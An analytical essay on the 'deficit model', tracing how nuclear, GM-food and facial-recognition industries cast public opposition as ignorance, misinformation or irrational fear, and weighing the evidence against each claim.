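# How technology industries portray public concern about risk as ignorance or misinformation

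## What the deficit model says and where it came from

Companies and trade bodies whose technology meets public opposition often say that people object because they do not understand the technology or have been told something false about it. J. H. Fremlin's 1985 book *Power Production: What are the Risks?*, though not company literature, made the same argument about public fear of nuclear power in Britain. Fremlin wrote that the things we eat, drink and breathe carry enormously greater hazards than the energy supplies people worry about. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) reproduces a passage in which Fremlin added that the misplaced worry was "not due to public stupidity, but to ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation" from media hungry for frightening stories.

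Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the view that people oppose a technology because they lack scientific knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will bring acceptance. A company, trade body or government that publicly explains its critics' objections this way is using a deficit framing.

### The critics chose the name

Opponents of the deficit model invented its name, so hardly anyone has championed the idea under that label. Ahteensuu (2012), in *Ignorance, Attitudes, and Science Communication in the Debate on Genetic Engineering*, credits the name to social scientists of the 1980s who wanted to expose the assumptions behind much science communication. Nerlich searched for the earliest use and found a footnote in which Brian Wynne, who studied science and its publics at Lancaster University, claimed to have coined it. Wynne had used the name in a draft paper for a workshop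 in Lancaster in May 1988. The workshop was part of a British research programme of eleven projects on how the public understands science, one of which British Gas supported.

Two articles in the same 1991 issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* referred to a deficit model. The physicist John Ziman, introducing a research programme, wrote that a "simple 'deficit' model" could not make sense of the results. *Knowledges in Context* (Wynne, 1991), from the same programme, used the term "cognitive deficit model".

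Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, reported that British adults averaged about eleven correct answers on a quiz of twenty questions, some as simple as whether the earth goes round the sun. He found this very distressing and wanted schools and the media to do something about it, but he argued that ignorance alone explained too little. The people who did badly on direct questions about scientific inquiry had an excellent grasp of the practical logic of drug testing. Most people said they were interested in discoveries and inventions, more so than in sport or politics, but felt worse informed about them. People also judged experts partly by what the experts stood to gain, whether the information came from a public body or a private company.

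### The Bodmer report

Critics of the deficit model usually treat as its official statement *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. It is known as the Bodmer report, after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who led the working group that the society's council appointed in 1983. The group's members included the broadcaster David Attenborough and Ziman. In a retrospective also titled *The Public Understanding of Science*, Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall that British scientists felt under attack at the time. Bodmer's group thought that hostility to science, or even indifference, weakened the nation's industry.

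Two passages on nuclear power come closest to the deficit model. In one, the group observed that some people seemed to want a nuclear plant free from risk, and replied that there is no such thing as zero risk. In the other, it asked why people demand absolute safety from reactors and medicines but accept much lower standards in private transport. It briefly allowed that beliefs about "the power of large organizations" and individual freedom might have something to do with it, but named as a major cause the mistaken impression that science can deliver absolute safety, together with poor knowledge of comparative risks.

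Elsewhere the group was more careful than its reputation suggests. It wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus" and that it would improve public decisions, though not because people would then make the "right" ones. Nerlich reread the report and found no real endorsement of the deficit model. Ziman, a member of the group, was more critical. In *Big ideas in the vernacular* (1997), a book review for Times Higher Education, he called the report "long on assertions but short on evidence". His example was the assertion that people who heard more about science would accept its claims more readily. He wrote that he and some other members had doubted this and had managed to get a suggestion for social research into the text.

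That suggestion is there. The group asked whether people who understand more science use it when they form attitudes on public policy, and recommended funding a study. It also admitted that nearly all its evidence of public ignorance came from people who worked in science. Nerlich and Ziman both seem to me partly right, because the group suspected that the deficit model was true on some subjects, especially nuclear safety, but knew that nobody had tested it.

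The chapter on industry matters more for what came later, because a company reading it quickly could accept its advice to educate the public and overlook the conditions attached. The group wrote that firms have "a major task in educating the public" about the science behind their activities, because rumours and half-truths will otherwise circulate. It also asked firms to be open about risks, and insisted that the aim was to improve understanding and not to sell industry.

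Official opinion in Britain has since moved away from the deficit model. A House of Lords committee criticised it in 2000 for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge, and a 2026 Royal Society report that returns to Bodmer's themes describes a shift towards dialogue. But scientists and policymakers still use the model. Essayists in the Boston Review suggest that one reason is that it explains public hostility simply and offers a remedy that requires little of the institutions themselves.

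### Four assumptions that can come apart

Ahteensuu separates four assumptions in the deficit model: the public is ignorant of science, it has negative attitudes towards science or particular technologies, the ignorance underlies those attitudes, and one-way communication from scientists to citizens can remedy the ignorance. People tend to accept or reject these assumptions together, but any of them can be true while others are false.

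People can know little about a technology without being hostile to it. Few could explain how meteorologists produce a weather forecast, but almost everybody accepts forecasts. A reader of Nerlich's essay raised this case and suggested that people put up with not knowing because they can check the result the next day. Low knowledge also goes with mild attitudes in the case of genetically modified (GM) food. In the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015), the summary of an American workshop, the psychologist William Hallman reports a 2013 survey in which a quarter of respondents had not known that GM food existed and only 43% knew that supermarkets sold it. Dominique Brossard told the same workshop that strong opponents and strong supporters each made up about a tenth of the American public, and that roughly a third did not care.

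People who understand science also sometimes oppose research. In the British survey that Ziman described, people who understood more science were more supportive of obviously useful work, such as better computers, but more opposed to research on human embryos.

Suppose next that a town knows little about reactors and does not want one. The two facts may be unrelated. Perhaps the operator hid a leak ten years ago, and the residents would object just as firmly however well they understood reactors. To show that ignorance causes the opposition, a researcher needs evidence that residents would object less if they knew more, not just that people who know little object.

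Education can fail to ease public concern even where ignorance caused it. Hallman found that people overestimate how much they know about food production, and people who think they already know are unlikely to read a leaflet about it. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* describes a study in which teaching people the science behind GM food made their attitudes more positive, and presents this as some support for the deficit model. The result does give the model some support, but it doesn't show that ignorance caused their doubts, because a good lesson might also win over people whose doubts had another cause.

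A defender of the model might narrow it to the negative attitudes that do come from ignorance. Ahteensuu rejects this because it makes the theory empty. The theory would then be that ignorance explains opposition wherever ignorance explains opposition.

### Ignorant, misled or afraid

In public, industries rarely recite four assumptions. They say one of three things about their opponents, and each points to a different remedy.

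Technology industries may say that people worry about a technology's risks because they do not know enough about it. The fault then lies with schools, or with scientists and companies that have explained themselves badly, and the remedy is to teach people through leaflets, open days, school visits and factual advertisements.

Technology industries may say that somebody has misled the public. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the people who spread them know they are false. Being misinformed differs from simply not knowing, so correcting someone's false belief that GM food causes a disease is a different task from introducing GM food to someone who has never heard of it. Industries that give this explanation also blame someone, usually a campaign group or the press, so they may try to discredit whoever made the claim as well as correct it.

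Companies may instead say that people are irrationally afraid. If so, more facts should not help much, since the fear did not come from facts. A company that believes this will turn to reassurance and softer language, or will ask the government to decide without waiting for the public to calm down. This is the harshest of the three claims because it implies that opponents have no standing to argue, while the other two leave room for a conversation afterwards.

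Speakers often mix these explanations. In one sentence, Fremlin described the public as ignorant, misinformed and frightened, though not stupid. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, suggests why such explanations return after critics think they have refuted them. Officials begin by calling a dispute about a technology a "risk issue", and experts then assess the risk. On that description, anyone who still objects must either not know the risk science or reject it, so only some version of the deficit explanation is left. Defining the dispute this way excludes from the start the possibility that the objector was talking about something else, such as who controls the technology or whether anyone needs it.

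### Using the framing and being right

Researchers can find out whether an industry uses the deficit framing by reading its press releases, advertisements, speeches and testimony to legislators. Finding out whether the framing is true takes surveys and experiments with the people who object, because an industry may use the framing whether or not it is true. A company's financial interest in the claim that its critics are ignorant is a good reason to check the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Some opponents of nuclear power do hold false beliefs about radiation. A company may also sincerely believe its framing and be wrong.

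The research that critics say has refuted the deficit model is narrow, as Besley and Yeo (2026) point out in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*. It found that one kind of knowledge, the textbook kind, is only weakly related to favourable attitudes to science. Besley and Yeo see substantial evidence that well-designed communication about risks, benefits or trustworthiness can change what people believe and feel, even when it is one-way. At the 2015 workshop, David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, likewise warned scientists not to "overcorrect" and treat facts as irrelevant.

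### Four technologies and three explanations

Most of the evidence comes from four disputes. Nuclear power stations split atoms, usually of uranium, and turn the heat into electricity; opponents worry about accidents and radioactive waste. GM food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered using laboratory techniques, and the most common worry in American polls is whether it is safe to eat. Biometrics means identifying people by bodily features such as the face, fingerprints or iris. Police forces and border agencies use it, and objectors fear surveillance and mistaken identity. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and objections range from lost jobs to the loss of human control.

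There are three competing explanations for public opposition to a technology. The first is the deficit model, which says that people lack knowledge, and which Ahteensuu defends as at least part of the truth in many cases. The second is that people distrust the competence or honesty of the companies and regulators involved, as Wynne concluded from interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The third is that people understand the technology well enough but do not want it, because it conflicts with their values or because they would bear the burdens while others got the benefits.

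More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, but they predict different things. If people object because they lack knowledge, better-informed people should object less, and good information should persuade the rest. If they object because of distrust, the same facts should persuade them when they come from one source but not another, and opposition should depend more on the institution's record than on people's quiz scores. If they object because of their values or interests, opposition should persist among people who know the science and trust the company. A homeowner, for example, might accept every figure in the safety report and still not want the reactor at the end of the road.

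## Nuclear power and GM food: opposition described as irrational fear and scientific illiteracy

Doctors described opposition to nuclear power as a mental health problem while there were still only a handful of nuclear power stations. In 1957 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together specialists in psychiatry, radiation medicine, public health and anthropology, along with science journalists, to study how atomic energy affected people's emotions. It published their report in 1958.

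*Mental Health Aspects of the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959), an editorial in the South African Medical Journal, summarised a group's findings for doctors. The group expected widespread anxiety because many people struggled to separate power stations from bombs in their minds. It also took seriously the disruption atomic power might bring to work and communities, and thought the effects on mental health would be both good and bad.

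The group was much harsher on people who objected to particular plants. It wrote that communities irrationally opposed atomic plants even after officials had shown them evidence that the plants posed no risk to their health, and it blamed a fear of the bomb that had carried over to power stations. It also complained that few political leaders had thorough scientific training and that some reacted to the pace of change with hostility to atomic energy. It wanted psychiatrists to advise governments on helping people adjust.

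The group's own evidence gave little support to its diagnosis. A survey of psychiatrists in eight countries, meant to uncover hidden nuclear anxiety, found almost none, because patients did not talk about atomic energy. The group recommended a larger role for mental health experts anyway. People near one plant also had a more ordinary reason to worry. In October 1957, shortly before the group met, a reactor caught fire at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, and the authorities poured away milk from farms across some 500 square kilometres because of radioactive iodine.

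Psychiatrists who worked for nuclear agencies were not always so severe. *A Psychological Perspective of the Nuclear Energy Controversy* (Pahner, 1976) came out of a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power. Pahner described anxiety as an expected response to rapid change, and a useful one because it makes people readier to act. In Pahner's view, the nuclear debate let people argue about opaque bureaucracies, the distribution of wealth and power, and how fast an economy should grow. Wynne later made a similar argument against the nuclear establishment. But a 1991 article in the IAEA Bulletin still traced public emotion about the atom to its association with alchemy, beginning with Ernest Rutherford's warning to a colleague in 1901 not to call their discovery "transmutation".

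### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Some officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the blog of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975. But the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, wondered after meeting Rasmussen whether the agency dared to attempt such a study yet.

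According to *Technical Staff Analysis Reports Summary*, Rasmussen's team listed possible accidents, estimated how likely each was to release radioactivity and how much it would harm people's health, and compared the result with other risks.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate the probabilities. An engineer starts with a failure, such as emergency pumps that do not start, and works backwards through everything that could cause it, including a broken motor, a valve somebody left closed, and a loss of electricity. The engineer gives each cause a probability, from operating records where they exist, and combines them. If two backup generators each fail to start once in a hundred tries, both will fail once in ten thousand tries. That holds only if nothing can disable both at once, as a flood could if they were in the same basement. The team made some allowance for such shared causes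 but had little data on them.

The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) compared the risk from reactors with other risks. It estimated that fires, explosions, air crashes, dam failures and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than a hundred reactors to kill large numbers of people. One chart showed the curve for reactors next to the curve for meteor strikes. A table gave an American's yearly chance of dying as one in 4,000 from a motor accident, one in two million from lightning and one in five billion from a reactor accident.

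The charts in these comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained that nobody had figures for the long-term illnesses that follow fires or dam failures, so the comparison was consistent only for early deaths. The reason is fair, but the rule excluded most of the deaths that people fear from radiation. For the worst accident it considered, the team estimated about 3,300 early deaths, followed by about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some thirty years. The charts therefore omitted roughly 45,000 cancer deaths. The accompanying text did mention cancers, but said that even after a large accident the increase would be hard to detect among the normal number.

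The summary also compared the 55,791 deaths counted on American roads in 1969 with a figure for meltdown deaths that came entirely from the model, because no commercial reactor had melted down. In small notes under the charts, the team gave its probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction. It studied only accidents at water-cooled power reactors, so its figures did not cover radioactive waste, uranium mining or sabotage.

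Rasmussen's team wrote that it had made its comparisons without judging whether nuclear risks were acceptable, and that a "broader segment of society" should decide that.

Scientists criticized the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The committee praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the executive summary described the full report badly. The summary "has lent itself to misuse in the discussion of reactor risks", in words reproduced by WISE International, a network that campaigns against nuclear power. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable. The Carter administration was trying to speed up approval of new plants at the time, as *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of public television's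 The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, pointed out in the following days.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, defended the study after reviewing it in more detail than the Lewis Committee had. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's numbers were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably too pessimistic.

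### Three Mile Island

Two months later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania weakened part of that argument. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although engineers did not learn that until the 1980s.

Metropolitan Edison, which ran the Three Mile Island plant, at first gave reassurances about the accident. By the afternoon, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor was telling reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led officials to believe. Fabrikant, who worked on the accident's behavioural effects for the president's commission of inquiry, describes managers, officials and the public as uncertain for four days about how serious it was. The company was therefore poorly placed to accuse the public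 of misunderstanding the accident.

In July 1979 Dresser Industries paid for a large advertisement in the Wall Street Journal headlined "I was the only victim of Three-Mile Island". Dresser had made the valve that stuck open during the accident. The speaker in the advertisement was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and it concluded that "Reactors are not dangerous." Teller had suffered a heart attack after weeks of defending nuclear power in Washington, and blamed it on the work of rebutting the actress Jane Fonda and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

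Teller's argument about physical harm to the public at Three Mile Island was reasonable. The containment building held, and the average dose to people within fifty miles was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The president's commission concluded that the main health effect was mental stress. Epidemiologists have since disagreed about whether cancer rose among people downwind, but most studies have found no clear effect.

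The industry's claims about probability held up less well. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by March 1979, so the estimate implied about a one in fifty chance of any melt by then. One accident can't refute the estimate, but it should have made people doubt it. Tokuhata, the state's head of epidemiological research, put "unlikely events" in quotation marks in *Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident and Its Effect on the Surrounding Population* (1984).

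The technical analysis in Rasmussen's full report held up better than the summary. It had identified small leaks and human error as bigger threats than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. The commission of inquiry found that, after years without a public injury, the belief that reactors were safe had become a conviction, and that this attitude had to change.

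Public opinion had already moved before the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 58% of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971. Support fell through the 1970s, and by 1980 only 28% were willing and 63% were opposed. The paper also cited a thirteen-year study that found a predominantly negative slant in coverage of nuclear energy, and quoted people who blamed the press, including the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of a "nuclear hysteria" in the early 1980s. But Krauthammer was complaining about fear of nuclear apocalypse, which suggests he meant war rather than power stations.

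### Nuclear phobia

The most influential version of the diagnosis came from Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland. In 1980 the Media Institute, a Washington organisation that monitored how journalists covered business, published his *Nuclear Phobia: Phobic Thinking About Nuclear Power*. DuPont later told the television programme Frontline, in *Dr. Robert DuPont*, that a journalist had asked him to watch the networks' news coverage of nuclear power from the previous eleven years. He watched thirteen hours of tape and concluded that nearly all of it was a "what if" story about things that had almost happened or might happen, whereas most news is about things that did happen.

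It is unclear whether the nuclear industry paid for any of this. DuPont said that he had no economic stake in nuclear power. The US Energy Department later agreed to give him $85,000 to find out whether people could overcome their fear of nuclear power, according to *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), a Washington dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. DuPont told the paper that the fear was "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited by the political opposition to nuclear electricity".

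DuPont thought that four things make people more afraid of a risk than its size warrants: harm that would come all at once, control by someone else, a technology they think they can do without, and unfamiliarity. People accept 150 deaths a day on the roads, he said, but a single plane crash is news around the world. He considered unfamiliarity the most important factor because it suggested a cure. He argued that people overcome a phobia of lifts by riding in them, and that facts help very little. So he wanted the public to tour power stations and meet the engineers, and he favoured building reactors in the middle of big cities, where people would see them every day.

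DuPont's own examples weaken the claim that opponents of nuclear power are irrationally afraid. He observed that familiarity reduces fear of anything, however dangerous, and gave cigarettes as the example. He also said that workers inside nuclear plants were so unafraid that managers had to threaten to fire them to make them follow safety routines. If he is right, living beside a reactor would calm people whether or not the reactor was safe, and their calm would not be evidence of who had judged the risk correctly.

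The comparison with phobia is also strained. Most people with a phobia of lifts would like to use them and usually admit that their fear is out of proportion, whereas few opponents of a reactor want it built. DuPont explained that people resent radiation that somebody else imposes on them. That is a dispute about who gets to decide, which needs a vote or a planning hearing rather than psychiatric treatment, but he went on to call the anti-nuclear movement's view of it "paranoid".

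The psychologists Levi and Holder tested the claim in two surveys of Californian students. For *Nuclear Power* (1986), they gave 210 students a questionnaire about the Diablo Canyon power plant, measuring their anxiety, attitudes to nuclear war and concern for the environment. Students who accepted nuclear power tended to care less about environmental causes and to believe experts' assurances of safety more. For *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1988), they surveyed 289 undergraduates at a college near a plant. Supporters and opponents knew the same number of facts about nuclear power and scored alike on the emotional measures. The only thing opponents feared more was a safety problem at the plant itself, and they trusted officials less. If DuPont's theory were right, one would expect opponents to be more anxious in general, or at least less well informed. But students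 at one college are a narrow sample, and a survey can't rule out that some people elsewhere did have something like a phobia.

The diagnosis of irrational fear persisted despite the evidence against it. In March 2011, while three reactors were melting down at Fukushima, NPR interviewed DuPont as an expert on the fear of nuclear energy for *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011). He called the American reaction far out of proportion and mentioned people in California who were taking potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He was right about the Californians, who were an ocean away from the plant.

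### Japan's safety myth and harmful rumours

Utilities and ministries told towns that hosted nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen there, a claim Japanese critics call *anzen shinwa*, or "safety myth". Regulators came close to writing this claim into the rules. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission adopted guidelines under which operators did not have to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the grounds that somebody could be expected to repair the lines or the generators. Two years later the commission left precautions against severe accidents to the operators' discretion.

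On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled most of its backup generators, many of which were in basements. Fault-tree calculations can be unreliable when one event disables several backups at once. Three reactors melted down and about 160,000 people left their homes. In 2008, engineers at the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated that a wave of more than fifteen metres could reach the site, and managers had asked for more study.

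In October 2012 a reform task force inside TEPCO said managers had not installed new safety equipment partly because they worried that host communities would conclude the plants were unsafe, and that lawsuits and anti-nuclear campaigns would gain strength. The company had treated public anxiety as a danger and left its reactors less safe to avoid provoking it, which is the clearest case I know of an industry's beliefs about its critics causing physical damage.

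The claim that severe accidents could be disregarded proved wrong. By 2011, the world's power reactors had suffered three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 14,500 reactor-years, or roughly one every 5,000 reactor-years. That is about four times the rate the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated, although the study covered only American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different.

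A different reassurance, that radiation from such an accident would physically harm few members of the public, has held up well at Fukushima. domain-b's *Nuclear disaster radiation affects mental health worse than physical health* (2015) quotes researchers in The Lancet who expected no discernible physical effects, because doses to the public were low, but found devastating psychological and social problems. They attributed these largely to differences in how people perceived the risk. More than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, many of them elderly, also died from the strain of evacuation and displacement. Irrational fear does not explain all of this harm, since officials ordered most of the evacuations and many families had to choose between frightening options with poor information.

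Reference material from Japan's Ministry of the Environment covers residents' worry about radiation under "psychological effects". The material also mentions the argument, made in reports on Chernobyl, that the WHO overestimated anxiety and underestimated physical effects.

Officials called the economic harm *fūhyō higai*, usually translated as "harmful rumours" or "reputational damage". The term refers to the losses farmers and fishers suffer when buyers avoid food that has passed its radiation tests. The losses were real, and the government's guidelines required TEPCO to compensate for them. Farmers and fishers also used the term. But it shifts blame from TEPCO, whose reactors leaked, to shoppers who hesitate to buy Fukushima produce.

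The argument became most intense over the contaminated water that TEPCO had collected in about a thousand tanks. The company filtered out most of the radioactive substances but could not remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that other nuclear plants also discharge into the sea. For years officials discussed the water as though tritium were the only radioactive substance left in it. In 2018, TEPCO acknowledged that about four-fifths of the treated water still contained others above the legal limits for release, and said it would filter the water again.

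Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant in August 2023, after the IAEA had concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Tritium levels measured since then have remained far below the limits. China responded to the release by banning all Japanese seafood. Japanese officials called the ban unscientific, and the evidence about health supported them.

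In 2015 TEPCO and the Japanese government promised fishers that they would not release treated water from the Fukushima plant without the understanding of the people concerned. Days before the release, the head of the national fisheries federation told the prime minister that fishers understood the scientific case for safety better than before but still opposed the plan, because scientific safety alone would not reassure customers. The government went ahead. Officials seem to have used "understanding" to mean that fishers would grasp the science, while the fishers had meant that they would agree.

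### GM food: lists of myths and GMO Answers

GM food has had no accidents like those in nuclear power, so its makers could defend their record with more confidence, but this helped them little in Europe. The American seed company Monsanto ran an advertising campaign in 1998 to try to win Europeans over. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States, and in 2013 Monsanto said that it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the European Union.

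In 2013 EuropaBio, the trade association for European biotechnology companies, published *Science Not Fiction*, in which it listed myths about GM crops and gave its answers to them. The industry did have false claims to answer. In September 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini had published a study that included photographs of rats with large tumours, which they had developed after eating GM maize. The team had used small groups of a breed that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper in November 2013.

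A list of myths works well against a factual claim like Séralini's, which experiments can show to be wrong. Many objections to GM crops are instead forecasts or judgements, for example that a few companies will end up controlling the seed supply, or that European farmers do not need the crops. Reasonable people can dispute these, but it makes little sense to call them fiction. The title offered only two categories, fact and fiction, so objections that were not facts had to be classed as fiction.

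In the United States the industry chose a softer approach. In July 2013 the Council for Biotechnology Information, whose members included Monsanto, DuPont, Syngenta and Bayer, launched GMO Answers, a website where anyone could post a question about GM crops and read an expert's reply. The launch came between state ballots in California and Washington on whether to label GM food. The site's organisers conceded that companies had explained the technology badly, and so portrayed the public as uninformed through no fault of its own.

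The format depended on readers' trust in the experts. In 2015 the New York Times reported that Ketchum, the public relations firm that ran the site, had drafted some answers that a plant scientist at the University of Florida then used almost word for word. Monsanto had also given the university $25,000 for the scientist's work explaining biotechnology to the public. This doesn't show that the answers were false, but it means that readers who came to the site because they distrusted the industry were given some answers written largely by its public relations firm and published under a professor's name.

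### Which assurances about GM crops held

The evidence supports the assurance that approved GM foods are safe to eat. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. The committee also compared disease in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with disease in Britain and western Europe, where they have eaten little of it. If GM food caused much cancer, obesity or kidney disease, rates in the two regions should have diverged, but the committee found no such pattern. Although these comparisons would miss a small effect, and the findings don't cover foods not yet developed, this is about as strong as evidence for the safety of a whole class of foods gets.

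The industry's assurances about farming proved less accurate. In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that many GM crops tolerate. Within a decade farmers in Georgia were fighting Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that glyphosate no longer killed, and resistant weeds have since become a serious problem across the American South and Midwest. Keeping GM crops separate from others also proved harder than companies had suggested. In 2000 an environmental coalition found that taco shells sold in supermarkets contained StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals because of doubts about allergies. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists then tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused the reactions.

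The effects of GM crops on pesticide use and yields remain in dispute, partly because they vary by crop and country. A 2014 analysis by the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim covered 147 studies and found that GM crops had cut chemical pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%, with larger gains in developing countries. The National Academies committee looked at US national data and found no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth in yields. Insect-resistant crops reduced insecticide spraying in the United States, while herbicide-tolerant crops coincided with heavier use of glyphosate.

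### Europe's argument over new genomic techniques

By 2025 the European dispute had moved on to what the EU calls new genomic techniques. These include CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place and lets breeders alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing GM law, which requires long safety assessments and labels. In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding.

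Supporters sometimes still described opposition as irrational fear. In January 2024 the campaign group WePlanet organised an open letter, signed by more than thirty Nobel laureates, that urged members of the European Parliament to reject "anti-science fearmongering". Official language was milder in 2025. When negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the main terms that December, the governments presented the deal as a way to make Europe's food systems more competitive and sustainable. The industry talked about drought, farmers' costs and falling behind the United States and China, and asked for rules based on science. Opponents spoke of "new GMOs" and deregulation.

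Much of the argument depends on those competing names. If gene-edited wheat is the same as conventional wheat, a special label would only mislead shoppers into suspecting a danger, so the deal requires labels on the seed but not on the bread. Supporters have a good scientific case that a small edit carries no more risk than the random mutations breeders have long produced with radiation and chemicals, which EU law has never required anyone to label. Organic farmers and many environmental groups want the label for other reasons. Organic rules will still forbid the plants, and companies can patent them, so farmers and shoppers may want to avoid them even if they believe they are safe to eat, but shoppers will have no label to go by.

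## Facial recognition and identity cards: opposition described as myth

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell cameras, alarms and identity systems, responded soon afterwards with *Face Facts*. *Face Facts* listed myths with the facts under each, much as EuropaBio had done in answering critics of GM crops. It said that calls for bans rested on "a misleading picture of how the technology works and its real-world uses".

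In its introduction, the association blamed public confusion on television, films, "biased media narratives" and reports "designed to create fear and mistrust", along with stories of abuses abroad that American law would never allow. Later it gave a milder explanation, saying that facial recognition comes in many forms, that people use it for very different purposes, and that specialists give some words meanings outsiders do not expect.

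Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists made from other photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison. Police more often compare a picture of an unknown person with every photograph in a database. They can ask for every photograph that scores above a chosen threshold, or for the ten or fifty highest scores, however low those are. Either way, the software may return a photograph of someone else, which engineers call a false positive.

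### The human check

The second of the seven myths the association listed is "You can be misidentified by law enforcement due solely to facial recognition errors." The association replied that the software cannot misidentify anyone, because it does not make the final decision. If police ask for the three highest-scoring photographs and one shows the right man, the other two are false positives, but the system is supposed to work that way. A trained analyst then compares the faces, and detectives look for other evidence. The association wrote that every known police use in the United States included human review.

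Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks on a false facial recognition match in February 2019, but the case became public only later. The first such arrest to become widely known was that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 over a theft from a Shinola shop. According to Williams's complaint, as Good Morning America reported it, police showed six photographs, including his driving licence picture, to a security guard who had seen the theft only on video. The guard picked Williams. The police department said that it did not make arrests "based solely on facial recognition" and that an investigator had reviewed the video, interviewed witnesses and held a photo line-up.

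That is the association's answer to its second myth, and it may be literally true, but the line-up was a poor check. The ACLU of Minnesota, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that the person the software picks will probably look more like the suspect than the people in the five "filler" photographs do, so a witness is more likely to choose that person even when the match is wrong. The national ACLU says that Detroit police obtained warrants for Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff based only on a false match and a line-up built around it. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, and its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match followed directly by a line-up.

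Police wrongly arrested Kimberlee Williams because of a false facial recognition match, and she spent six months in jail. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition, and the bank passed the resulting name to detectives in Maryland, who may have known nothing about the software or its settings. The ACLU of Georgia lists at least thirteen other Americans whom police wrongly arrested because of a false match.

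A match can also outweigh evidence of innocence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police arrested a man even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. Prosecutors later cleared him. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million.

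In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Osorio alleges that a detective relied on a face match alone, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what he did. The association had presented good practice as what police actually do, and if Osorio is right, a police officer did what it had called a myth.

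The known cases are few compared with the many thousands of searches that American police run, although other cases may not have come to light. The association also reasonably argued that a ban would make police depend more on eyewitnesses. It cited the Innocence Project's finding that mistaken eyewitnesses were the key factor in 71% of the American wrongful convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. In the Detroit cases, police combined the weaknesses of facial recognition and eyewitness identification.

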